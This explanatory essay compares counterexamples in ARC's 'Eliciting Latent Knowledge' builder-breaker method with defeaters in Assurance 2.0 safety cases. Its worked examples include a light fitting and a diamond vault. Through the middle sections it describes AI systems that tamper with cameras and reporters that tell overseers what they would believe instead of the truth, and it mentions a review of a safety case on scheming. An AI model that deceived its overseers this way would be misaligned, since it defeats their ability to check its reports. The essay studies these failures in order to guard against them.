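# Counterexamples to AI alignment proposals and defeaters in safety assurance

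## Counterexamples and defeaters

A counterexample in AI alignment research is a possible situation in which a proposed way of training an AI system gives a bad result. A defeater in safety engineering is a stated reason to doubt some part of the argument that a system is safe. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, often raise counterexamples to proposals that nobody has built yet. Safety engineers raise defeaters to arguments about real systems, such as aircraft software and medical devices, where somebody must decide whether the system may go into service.

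In both practices, people make a case for trusting something and then look for ways the case could fail. They differ in how they treat an objection that nobody can answer. Under the strictest form of the alignment method, one such objection is enough to reject a proposal, even if the situation it describes is very unlikely. A safety engineer may keep a system despite such an objection, provided someone has examined it and explained why the remaining danger is tolerable.

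### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Many standards and guidelines essentially specify only the evidence that a developer must produce. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report in NASA's technical archive, the main novelty of an assurance case is that the developer must also write down the argument.

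Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe the argument in an assurance case as a tree of claims, linked by argument steps and grounded in evidence. They borrow an example from a tutorial by Michael Holloway of NASA. A teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants an assurance case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. Four subclaims support it: Tim has met the legal requirements for driving, he has had no accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Evidence, such as a licence or an insurance record, supports each subclaim. The argument step is the inference from the four subclaims to the top claim.

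Bloomfield and Rushby question that inference. They ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are enough. They would also want statistics and risk factors for young male drivers. Their doubt would remain even if all four claims about Tim were true.

A father who only collected points in Tim's favour might never think of it. This is confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what supports a belief one already holds. Hawkins (2025) lists it among the known weaknesses of safety cases in practice, along with cases that engineers write after the fact or treat as paperwork. To address these weaknesses, Hawkins proposes a process in which engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe. They can record what they find as defeaters.

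### Three kinds of defeater

Most practical arguments are defeasible, meaning that their reasons support the conclusion without guaranteeing it and new information can overturn it. The philosopher John Pollock, building on Roderick Chisholm, developed a theory of such reasons and what defeats them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. He distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the stated support does not establish the conclusion. An undercut conclusion may still be true.

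An observer sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red, then learns that red lamps are shining on it. The wall's appearance no longer supports the conclusion, but the observer has no new reason to think the wall is another colour, because a red wall would also look red under red lamps. The information about the lamps is an undercutting defeater. A decorator's invoice for white paint would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the wall is white.

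Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, applied these ideas to assurance cases. They write a defeasible argument in this form:

if E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

Here E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots at the end show that the list is open, because nobody ever knows all the exceptions. Goodenough and colleagues added the undermining defeater, a reason to distrust the evidence itself, to Pollock's pair. Bloomfield and Rushby credit them with this addition, but Goodenough and colleagues credit the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken, who described it in 2010.

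The argument "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen", adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, illustrates three kinds of defeater. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false, and this is a rebutting defeater. If both his parents were foreigners with no legal settlement in Bermuda when he was born, his birth there would not make him a citizen. This is an undercutting defeater, because the premise no longer supports the conclusion, but he might have become a citizen later by living in the United Kingdom and applying. If Harry was really born in London, the premise is false. This is an undermining defeater, and it leaves open whether he is British.

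Of the three defeaters, only the renunciation shows that Harry is not a citizen. This difference matters little to Goodenough and colleagues, who ask whether the argument justifies confidence in its conclusion. Any one of the defeaters, if true, removes that justification.

### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation supports a claim by listing the reasons it could be false and removing them one at a time. The idea comes from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that investigators establish scientific theories this way. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, a passed test adds no confidence until someone can say which doubt it removes.

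In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein use a hypothetical medical device to examine the claim that its keypad markings are unambiguous. An expert review that finds an ambiguity would rebut the claim, as would logged entry errors that trace back to the markings. The engineers have a review that found no ambiguity and logs that show no such errors, and a conventional assurance case would end with that evidence.

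Engineers using the eliminative method next look for reasons to doubt the clean results. The reviewers may have looked at an old version of the design, or reviewed it poorly. The logs may be inaccurate. Even accurate logs would prove little if there were too few trials to reveal every ambiguity, if the participants were unlike the real users, or if they used the device under unusual conditions. These six doubts replace the original two. In the example, the engineers eliminate four, leaving the doubts about atypical users and atypical conditions. Goodenough and colleagues admit that the engineers could go on raising doubts forever, but say that in practice they stop when no further doubt seems credible.

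At least one company has used the approach commercially. BlackBerry QNX reports that it used eliminative induction, the reasoning behind the method, for the 2018 certification of its operating system. Others prefer to argue directly that a system is safe. As Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, refuting "the system is unsafe" yields "the system is not unsafe", which in classical logic amounts to "the system is safe". But the refutation is only as good as the list of reasons the system might be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby say that since engineers cannot know they have found every hazard, an argument that goes hazard by hazard shows only that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

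### Defeaters that nobody can refute

Goodenough and colleagues in 2012 saw "only two choices" when a defeater turns out to be true. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, for example, the engineers can fix it, or they can narrow the claim to reliable operation above freezing and forbid use below freezing in the instructions.

Assurance 2.0, a stricter style of assurance case that Bloomfield and Rushby advocate, also allows some doubts to remain, provided engineers know about each one, examine it and make a conscious decision about it. The finished case must still be indefeasible, meaning so well supported that no credible new information would change the judgement.

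A reviewer may attach a note to a claim as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". From then on the claim counts as unsupported, meaning that nobody has shown it to be true or false, and Bloomfield and colleagues treat the case as open. To close it, the engineers can investigate the doubt and refute it or, if it proves right, repair the argument, the system, or both. Their remaining option is to leave the doubt as an unrefuted defeater and explicitly accept it as a residual risk, with a written justification that the risk is tolerable given its likelihood and the harm it would do.

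Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system built to withstand two faults, which experience suggests is enough for any expected mission. A third fault is still possible, and no argument can rule it out, so the engineers estimate its likelihood and consequences and record their decision. Once they have accepted the risk, they treat this defeater as false under the rules of Assurance 2.0 when working out whether the argument holds, even though a third fault is still just as possible.

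### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The alignment side of the comparison comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), particularly *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the problem described there, ELK for short, developers train a model, the predictor, to forecast what cameras and other sensors will show after a given series of actions. They then search for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions would produce good-looking images by tampering with the cameras, and the predictor would in some sense know this, because it could not otherwise forecast the images correctly. The problem is how to train an added part, the reporter, to answer questions honestly about what the predictor knows, including questions whose answers no person can check.

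Christiano and colleagues describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner sees what looks like the diamond on a screen, but it could be a fake or a picture that someone has placed in front of the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool those too, so the researchers would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still there and be able to trust its answer.

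To test ideas for doing this, they play a game between two roles, a builder and a breaker. One round has five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, for example training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail, including a description of how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder describes the reporter that they hope training will produce in that test case.
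4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. They can ask for more detail, point out inconsistencies, or argue that the strategy would produce the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins the exchange, the game returns to step 2 and the breaker looks for another counterexample. The breaker wins by describing a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer even though the model has the information to answer correctly, and the builder then needs a new strategy. Christiano and colleagues hope to end with either a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for practical tests, or a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of.

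### Possible, or tolerable

Step 5 lets a builder answer the breaker's scenario by showing that it is incoherent or that training would turn out well in it, but not by showing that it would rarely happen. Christiano and colleagues defend one of their own simplified test cases by observing that it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. If the predictor happens to work that way, "regardless of how likely that is", they write, the training strategy is not allowed to fail. They also say they are open to "weird" counterexamples, ones that seem plausible but unlikely.

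"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" excludes some logically possible counterexamples. One is a reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". The report sets this case aside on the grounds that realistic training methods would deal with it. Counterexamples therefore have to be plausible, though the report does not say exactly how plausible. This judgement concerns what training could produce in the situation described, not how likely that situation is.

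In Assurance 2.0, a defeater that nobody has refuted keeps the assurance case open, however weak it looks, until someone accepts it as a residual risk and gives reasons. Likelihood matters at that point, as part of a written justification that others can read and dispute.

Surviving the breaker justifies trying a strategy in practice, whereas a case that survives review supports deploying a system. The stricter rule therefore applies to the earlier, lower-stakes decision. ARC adopted this rule because it fears that methods that work on present systems will fail on far more capable ones with little warning.

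Goodenough and colleagues define a rebutting defeater as one that provides a counterexample to a claim, so an engineer could copy a breaker's scenario into an assurance case almost unchanged. The scenario would keep the case open, but somebody could then close it by arguing that the scenario is improbable enough to accept. A builder cannot win with that argument. Moving an objection the other way is just as awkward. The third fault, which the engineers examined and accepted, would simply count as a failure of the design in the builder's game, and their estimate of its likelihood would not help them. These differences raise the question of what an objection keeps and what it loses when it moves from one practice to the other.

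## A light fitting: how one objection affects a whole assurance case

Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an electrician installing a new light to show how Assurance 2.0 keeps track of objections. The top claim is "the light is OK". Three subclaims support it: the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK. The argument step also depends on a condition, called a side-claim. Here, the side-claim is that only the bulb, the switch and the wiring need to be checked.

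Each claim in the case is true, false or unsupported. A parent claim is true if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true, and unsupported otherwise. In the example, all four start out true, so "the light is OK" is also true.

The calculation can mark a weak case as true if nobody has challenged it. It checks only whether engineers have attached evidence to a claim, so people have to judge how good that evidence is. It also counts every argument step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it.

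### An objection about the future

Suppose a reviewer attaches a defeater to the side-claim, objecting that checking these three things is not enough. The bulb, switch and wiring may all work today, but one of them may fail next month.

Nobody has investigated this yet, so the defeater is unsupported. Even so, it makes the side-claim unsupported, whatever evidence the engineers had for it. The top claim becomes unsupported too, although the claims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all still true. A breaker in ARC's game has to do more work than this reviewer, because the breaker must defend a scenario against the builder.

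When the engineers investigate, they divide the defeater into three possibilities: the bulb is OK now but wears out, the switch is OK now but soon fails, or the wiring is OK now but soon fails. Any one of these would sustain the defeater, so Bloomfield and colleagues join them with "or". They join the three subclaims in the main argument with "and" because all three must be true for the light to work.

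The engineers look only at the bulb. They attach another defeater, "the bulb has a long life", to counter the possibility that it wears out. This would follow if the bulb is an LED or is labelled as lasting 10,000 hours, and they have evidence that it is an LED. They can now work out the statuses from the bottom up.

1. "The bulb is an LED" is true, because the engineers have evidence for it.
2. "The bulb has a long life" is true, because being an LED is enough.
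3. "The bulb is OK now but wears out" is false, because the engineers have declared "the bulb has a long life" to be its exact negation.
4. The claims that the switch and the wiring will soon fail are unsupported, because nobody has investigated them.
5. "Checking these three things is not enough" is unsupported. One true possibility would make it true, but none of the three is true.
6. The side-claim is unsupported, because the defeater against it is unresolved.
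7. "The light is OK" is unsupported, because its side-claim is.

The top claim was unsupported before anyone investigated, and the evidence about the LED has not changed that. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the engineers would normally concede the objection by adding the assumption that the light could fail in the near future. The defeater would then be true, and the top claim would still be unsupported. A reader therefore has to look at the defeater to find out what to do next. If it is unsupported, somebody needs to investigate further. If it is true, the engineers need to change the argument and perhaps the light.

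In this example, the engineers change the argument. They might redefine "OK" to mean that the light works now and should keep working for a specified time under a specified pattern of use. The new case has one branch about the present and one about the future, and the work on the defeater, suitably reversed, supports the second. They can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment for later readers.

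### What can make a claim false

"The bulb has a long life" is an exact defeater, meaning that it negates the claim it targets, so exactly one of the two is true. All other defeaters are exploratory. A true exploratory defeater leaves its target unsupported but not necessarily false, because it may cast doubt on the target without contradicting it.

Engineers write their claims in ordinary language, so the software cannot easily tell whether one claim negates another and relies on the engineers to declare a defeater exact. They can get this wrong, even with a light bulb. A bulb that was broken when it left the shop does not have a long life, but it is also not "OK now". Bloomfield and colleagues say that the engineers should explain in writing why the two claims are opposites, and refine the wording if necessary.

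Evidence can also show that a claim is false, but the claims that depend on it then become unsupported rather than false. If a test meant to show that the switch works shows that it is broken, "the switch is OK" is false, but "the light is OK" is only unsupported.

This looks overcautious for a light, but it follows from the general form of an argument step:

side-claim and subclaims → parent claim

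The arrow means that if everything on the left is true, the parent claim is true. If something on the left is false, the parent claim could be either true or false, so concluding that it must be false is a fallacy, known as denying the antecedent. One subclaim in the case for Tim as a safe driver was that he had never had an accident. If he has had one, that argument fails, but he may still be a safe driver whom somebody else ran into.

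Sometimes a parent claim is true only if all its subclaims are, so one false subclaim makes the parent false. The software does not mark the parent false in such cases, because it does not process the claims' meaning. Bloomfield and colleagues tell engineers to use an exact defeater instead.

The same caution makes objections harder to refute. Suppose the engineers go on to show that the switch and the wiring will last too. All three possibilities under the defeater are now false. But under the published rules, a step joined with "or" can make its parent true or unsupported, but never false, so the defeater remains unsupported and so does the top claim. This rule makes sense because the light might still fail in some fourth way, such as damp getting into the fitting. To refute the defeater, the engineers need an exact defeater, "checking these three things is enough", supported by the evidence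 that all three parts will last and a side-claim that nothing else matters. A reviewer could then challenge that side-claim.

The rules also cause a difficulty for eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and colleagues give a version of the example that starts from "the light is not OK" and refutes each reason it might be faulty. That version also joins the reasons with "or", so the rules, applied literally, would leave the light's status unsupported even after the engineers had refuted every reason.

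### The rules in software

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote these rules for Clarissa/ASCE, a set of tools built on a commercial editor for assurance cases. Their 2024 report notes that the software "does not currently support refutational reasoning", which is the part that deals with false claims. The report does show how to write the rules as a logic program, a set of conditions that a computer can check. The general rule is:

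parent_claim :- subclaims, sideclaims, -defeater

The parent claim holds if the subclaims and side-claims hold and the defeater is false. The minus sign means that someone must prove the defeater false. Failing to prove it true is not enough, so an uninvestigated doubt blocks the claim. If nobody has attached a defeater, engineers leave that condition out.

Later in 2024, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues) presented the developers' plugin for translating a case and its defeaters into a logic program, illustrated with ArduCopter, an open-source drone system. A user can query whether the top claim follows and, if it does not, run the opposite query to list the unresolved defeaters. In September, *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues) named refutational reasoning among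 the areas where Clarissa supports defeaters better than two competing tools. This is the developers' own comparison, and they report no test of it.

The commercial product's capabilities are less clear. An undated announcement, Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3*, describes features for adding defeaters, replying to them and hiding those that engineers have dealt with. It does not mention calculating whether claims are true, false or unsupported. The project's web page, *Assurance 2.0*, by Bloomfield and Rushby, lists logical assessment, defeaters and residual doubts among the things the tools handle, but does not specify whether the tools can now deal with false claims.

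### Refuted or tolerated

Engineers can also accept the defeater as a residual risk. As in the example of the third fault, it then counts as false, just like a refuted defeater.

Suppose two houses have the same light. In the first, the engineers refute the defeater by showing that the bulb, switch and wiring will all last and that nothing else matters. In the second, the light is in a cupboard and nobody investigates how long it will last. The engineers accept the defeater as a residual risk, writing that an early failure is unlikely and would only mean fetching a torch. The table compares these two outcomes with the earlier ones.

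| What has happened to the defeater | Defeater | Side-claim | "The light is OK" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has investigated it | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Engineers have answered it for the bulb only | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Engineers have shown it to be true | true | unsupported | unsupported |
| Engineers have refuted it | false | true | true |
| Engineers have accepted it as a residual risk | false | true | true |

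The last two rows are identical, although the engineers in the second house have no evidence that the light will last. Only the note on the defeater, which marks it as a residual risk and gives the reasons for accepting it, distinguishes the two cases. The calculation doesn't depend on how good those reasons are. If the light were above an emergency staircase and the engineers wrote the same sentence about fetching a torch, the calculation would still mark the top claim as true unless a person read the note and rejected it.

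Engineers may even accept a defeater that their own investigation has shown to be true, and it would then count as false.

This is less strange given the calculation's purpose, which Bloomfield and colleagues say is to find which parts of a case are still contested, not to settle whether contested claims are true. "False" here means roughly that the engineers have dealt with the objection. Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater "retired" if it has been refuted and "active" if nobody has refuted or accepted it. A case is open if it has active defeaters or is incomplete, and otherwise it is closed.

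The method also includes a separate check on accepted risks. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) list residual risks as one of four perspectives for assessing a case, and say that engineers should eliminate all but negligible ones. Assurance 2.0 therefore keeps a record of which objections engineers refuted and which they tolerated, but the status of the top claim does not show the difference. Someone used to ARC's method would want to know whether any counterexample still stands, and would have to read the notes on the accepted defeaters to find out.

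One issue in a recent review of an AI safety case was the absence of such notes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own argument and called them important, but said the case would still hold in the near future.

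The reviewers assumed that DeepMind regarded these defeaters as acceptable residual risks. They found no estimate of the risks' size and no explanation of why the risks were acceptable, so they concluded that the risks could not be accepted. However, DeepMind's case did not follow Assurance 2.0, so the reviewers were holding it to a requirement that DeepMind had not adopted. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had written the case as research or used it to decide on deployment, and they judged it by the standard for deployment.

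## The human simulator: a counterexample to training on easy questions

Engineers can add a breaker's counterexample to an assurance case just as they added the doubt about the light bulb. Its effect depends on the claim they attach it to. The first counterexample in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a good one to try because it applies to the strategy most people would think of first, which is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that it answers harder ones honestly too.

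### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues call their diamond vault the SmartVault. For each series of actions its AI system considers, the predictor forecasts the rest of the video from the camera footage so far.

People can judge the forecast video even if they cannot follow the actions that lead to it. The developers train another model to imitate these judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast scores best. A plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal can score as well as one that stops the thief.

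The predictor works in roughly two stages. It infers what is happening, then turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second output, attached after the first stage. It answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the same internal picture of events that the predictor uses to make the video. If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

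The developers cannot train the reporter on the most sophisticated plans, because people would often label them wrongly. Instead they let a weak AI operate the machinery, so people can understand everything that happens from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways people would easily notice. People answer questions about these episodes, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. Christiano and colleagues initially think this could work, because the predictor already understands the situation and the most natural way to answer questions may be to put that understanding into words.

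### Two reporters with the same score

To look for a failure, the breaker has to specify how the predictor works inside. In Christiano and colleagues' test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a diagram of facts about a situation. Arrows show which facts depend on which, and probabilities show how strongly. One fact might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another might be the voltage on a wire. The predictor fills in the first part of the video and the actions, works out how probable every other fact is, and uses those probabilities to forecast the second part of the video. If a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the net must represent the tampering somewhere, or the forecast would be wrong.

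People in the test case also reason with a Bayes net, but not the same one as the predictor. The predictor's net might record what is at each point in space, while the human net has a single entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". An honest reporter could search the predictor's points for the diamond and use the result to fill in the human entry. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that does this for every entry the direct translator. They admit that they cannot say in general what the right translations are, or even why such translations should exist.

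The human simulator takes from the predictor only what a person would see: the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the second part. It then works out what a person who saw these would believe and gives that as its answer.

In the training episodes, people's beliefs about what happened are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers. They therefore have the same loss, which measures how far a reporter's answers are from people's and which training reduces. Their answers begin to differ when a stronger AI proposes a plan that would fool people. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there. An owner who relied on the human simulator would again choose plans because they look good, including plans that tamper with the camera.

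Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an example closer to everyday work. Developers train a model to classify code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's verdicts as labels. Even if every verdict is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of whether the code is correct. Nobody would notice until the model was given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

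### What the breaker has to show

To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. A wrong answer alone is not enough, because any model can be mistaken.

A model can understand a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words in it. For example, a model can interpret "Is the diamond still in the room?" if it can predict what people would say about diamonds, rooms and fakes in all sorts of imagined situations.

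The answer is unambiguously wrong if the question is about something concrete and the situation is a clear example of it. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has clearly stolen it. If somebody replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, it is unclear whether the original diamond is still there, so the breaker cannot use that case as a counterexample. The method of theft can be as obscure as the breaker likes. In the online discussion of ARC's announcement of the report, co-author Ajeya Cotra explained that the robber might use technology beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

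Knowledge is the hardest of the three to establish. The best sign is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while reporting that the event didn't happen. If the predictor forecasts an image of a diamond because there will be a fake on the pedestal, and the reporter says that the real diamond is there, the breaker has a strong case. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so people have to judge whether the model knew from a list of informal signs. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the diamond's real location, and that this correlation improves the model's predictions.

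In the same online discussion, one of the ARC researchers described a state in which a box feeds the camera whatever a person would expect to see. A commenter replied that a predictor that treats this state exactly like the genuine one has no hidden knowledge of the difference. The researcher answered that the predictor does know about the tampering, because it caused the tampering and had to reason about it to predict what would follow.

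There is some evidence that real models contain knowledge they do not express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Azaria and Mitchell in which a language model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it to make its predictions, which the sign on ARC's list requires.

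### Which cases count

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real model is unlikely to reason with one tidy Bayes net. Their rule allows unlikely cases as long as they are coherent and possible, and a model could plausibly reason about parts of the world this way. Messier reasoning would not help the builder, since they expect it to make honest reporting harder, if anything. They also tried several other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them.

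The breaker can leave out most details of the imagined world, such as who is president, because they don't affect whether the strategy works. But the builder may ask for any detail that does matter, and the breaker must be able to supply it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect they could write it out in full.

Regularisation techniques discourage a model from fitting its data in needlessly complicated ways. Christiano and colleagues expect them to prevent the "banana" reporter but not the human simulator. People produced the labels, so imitating people is an obvious way to reproduce them. A builder may still argue that training would produce the direct translator.

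### The strategy as an assurance case

Suppose an engineer has trained a reporter on 1,000 easy questions and wants to rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend bringing evidence into a case in two steps. The evidence supports a claim about "something measured", such as how thoroughly the tests covered a program. This in turn supports a claim about "something useful", such as that the program contains no unreachable code. The engineer's case might look like this:

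- **Top claim:** this trained reporter is honest, even about questions that nobody can check.
- **Side-claim:** any reporter that matches people's answers to easy questions will answer hard ones honestly.
- **Measured claim:** the reporter's answers match all 1,000 labels.
- **Evidence:** the record of the training run.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not allow the engineer to leave out the side-claim and say only that a perfect score strongly suggests honesty. If the subclaims merely "strongly suggest" the parent claim, they say, either the step is fallacious or some subclaims are missing. Including the side-claim makes the missing assumption explicit, so a reviewer can challenge it.

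The human simulator is a counterexample to the side-claim because it matches people's answers to easy questions but misleads them about hard ones. A reviewer can write it as the exact defeater "some reporter that matches people's answers to easy questions will not answer hard ones honestly". If the breaker is right, this defeater is true and the side-claim is false. The top claim is then unsupported, but it could still be true, because it is about one particular reporter, which may be a direct translator.

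ARC wants a strategy that yields an honest reporter for every possible predictor. If "yields" means "is certain to yield", a strategy that could yield a human simulator for even one possible predictor fails this standard. If "yields" means only that training would in fact produce the direct translator every time, the strategy might still meet the standard, because Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter training would find.

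The same objection can therefore be a rebutting or an undercutting defeater, depending on the claim.

| Claim | Effect of the human simulator | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy is certain to yield an honest reporter for every possible predictor | The claim is false | rebutting |
| Any reporter that matches people's easy answers will answer hard questions honestly | The claim is false | rebutting |
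| This trained reporter is honest | The claim may be true, but the training record does not show it | undercutting |

A small change in wording can matter. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if "the system is safe" is unsupported, the engineers have more work to do, but if "the argument establishes that the system is safe" is unsupported, people outside the project will read it as false. An engineer who claimed that the training record establishes the reporter's honesty would be making the second kind of claim.

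Friedl and colleagues prove a formal version of the objection to the general claim. They assume that whoever marks the model's answers makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and that the training strategy may produce any model that does as well as possible in training. The strategy may therefore produce what they call an evaluation simulator, a model that reports what the marker would believe. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not show that any particular model is dishonest. It also assumes that the developers and the model describe the world using the same variables, so it does not cover the translation between two different Bayes nets that makes ARC's test case difficult.

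### Why a perfect score is no evidence

Assurance 2.0 has a way of checking whether evidence supports a useful claim. Engineers ask how likely they would be to see the evidence if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The statistician I. J. Good turned this comparison into a formula, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing in the Second World War. For evidence E and claim C, Good's measure is

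log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

where P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if the claim is false. A positive result favours the claim, a negative result counts against it, and zero means that the evidence makes no difference. With logarithms to base 10, a result of 1 means that the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true.

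Let C be "this trained reporter is honest" and E be "its answers match all 1,000 labels". Suppose for now that all the labels are right, that the predictor understands these simple episodes perfectly, and that a dishonest reporter would have to be a human simulator. Then an honest reporter and a human simulator would both be certain to match all 1,000 labels. Both probabilities are 1, so the log of their ratio is 0. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a claim with this neutral result is unsupported.

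More labels of the same kind do not help, because both reporters would match a million easy labels too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper on applying Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, describes a measure that gives new evidence more weight the more surprising it is, given the evidence engineers already have. By this measure, a perfect score on a second 1,000 easy questions would carry little weight, because engineers would expect it after a perfect score on the first 1,000.

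The result of exactly zero depends on the assumption that every dishonest reporter is a human simulator. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) points out that a measure of this type can only compare a hypothesis with its negation, and "not honest" covers many possibilities. Suppose the engineers think a dishonest reporter is equally likely to be a human simulator or a careless reporter, and that a careless reporter would almost certainly get at least one easy question wrong. A dishonest reporter then has a probability of about 0.5 of getting a perfect score, and Good's measure is log 2, or about 0.3. The perfect score is now weak evidence of honesty, but only because it makes carelessness unlikely. It still doesn't help distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

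### Ten wrong labels

Now suppose people labelled 10 of the 1,000 episodes wrongly. In each of the ten, a thief left a glass replica on the pedestal, and the people watching the video took it for the diamond. If the predictor represented the replica as glass, a direct translator would contradict those ten labels and match the other 990. A human simulator would reproduce the mistake and match all 1,000. Training rewards matching, so it favours the human simulator. If the engineers' reporter matches every label, that is therefore evidence against its honesty.

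The strength of this evidence depends on whether an honest reporter could have made the same mistake. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, and a truthful answer as one that is true. If the glass fooled the predictor as well, an honest reporter would give the wrong answer. Suppose the chance of this is one in ten, and the predictor is fooled either all ten times or never because every thief used the same trick. Then P(E | C) is 0.1, P(E | not C) is still 1 for a human simulator, and Good's measure is log 0.1 = −1.

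If the thieves had used ten unrelated tricks, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of fooling the predictor, an honest reporter would match all ten wrong labels with probability 10⁻¹⁰, and the measure would be −10. Ten different mistakes are therefore much stronger evidence than one mistake made ten times.

A strongly negative result makes the claim false, as a failed test of the switch would in the light fitting example. Bloomfield and colleagues set no numerical threshold and let engineers use rough estimates such as low, medium and high, so engineers would have to judge whether −1 is negative enough.

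The calculation also depends on people's mistakes following a pattern. If the ten labels were wrong because someone pressed the wrong key, simulating people's beliefs would not reproduce the errors, and a reporter that matched all 1,000 labels would probably have memorised the answers. Friedl and colleagues include this condition in another theorem. They prove that if the marker makes learnable mistakes in training, every "robustly capable" model is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable model earns the best possible score in every situation, including those unlike its training.

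Real training usually falls short of that ideal. Harris and colleagues describe experiments by Burns and others (2023) in which strong models trained on labels from weaker ones avoided some, but not all, of the weaker models' errors. A reporter might therefore stay honest despite a few bad labels, even though it would score slightly worse.

Christiano and colleagues treat wrong labels as a secondary problem, partly because they see several ways to reduce them. For example, developers could train another AI to point out how people might have been fooled, or find the few labels with an unusual influence on the reporter and recheck them. If the engineers correct the ten labels and retrain, both kinds of reporter match all 1,000. For a reporter with a perfect score, the measure then rises from −1 to 0. The claim that it is honest is unsupported again, because correcting the labels removes the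 evidence against honesty without adding any for it.

### Which reporter training tends to find

Good's measure leaves out how likely the engineers thought the claim was before they saw the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use it only to check whether evidence can distinguish a claim from its negation. To express confidence in the claim, they use P(C | E), the probability of the claim given the evidence.

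Bayes' rule connects the two. The odds on the claim after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio inside Good's logarithm. When all the labels are right, that ratio is 1, so Good's measure is zero and the odds stay the same. Engineers who had good reason to think that their training method produces a direct translator nine times out of ten would still be 90% confident after a perfect score, and if they had put the chance at one in ten, they would still be 10% confident.

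With the ten wrong labels and a result of −1, the engineers' confidence in the claim would fall from 90% to about 47%, or from 10% to about 1%. If they decided that −1 was strongly negative, they would mark the claim false under Assurance 2.0, even when its probability was still close to a half.

The measure therefore leaves out the training method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to find some reporters rather than others when several fit the data equally well. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about error-free marking leaves it out too, by assuming that the strategy does not favor any one of the models that do equally well.

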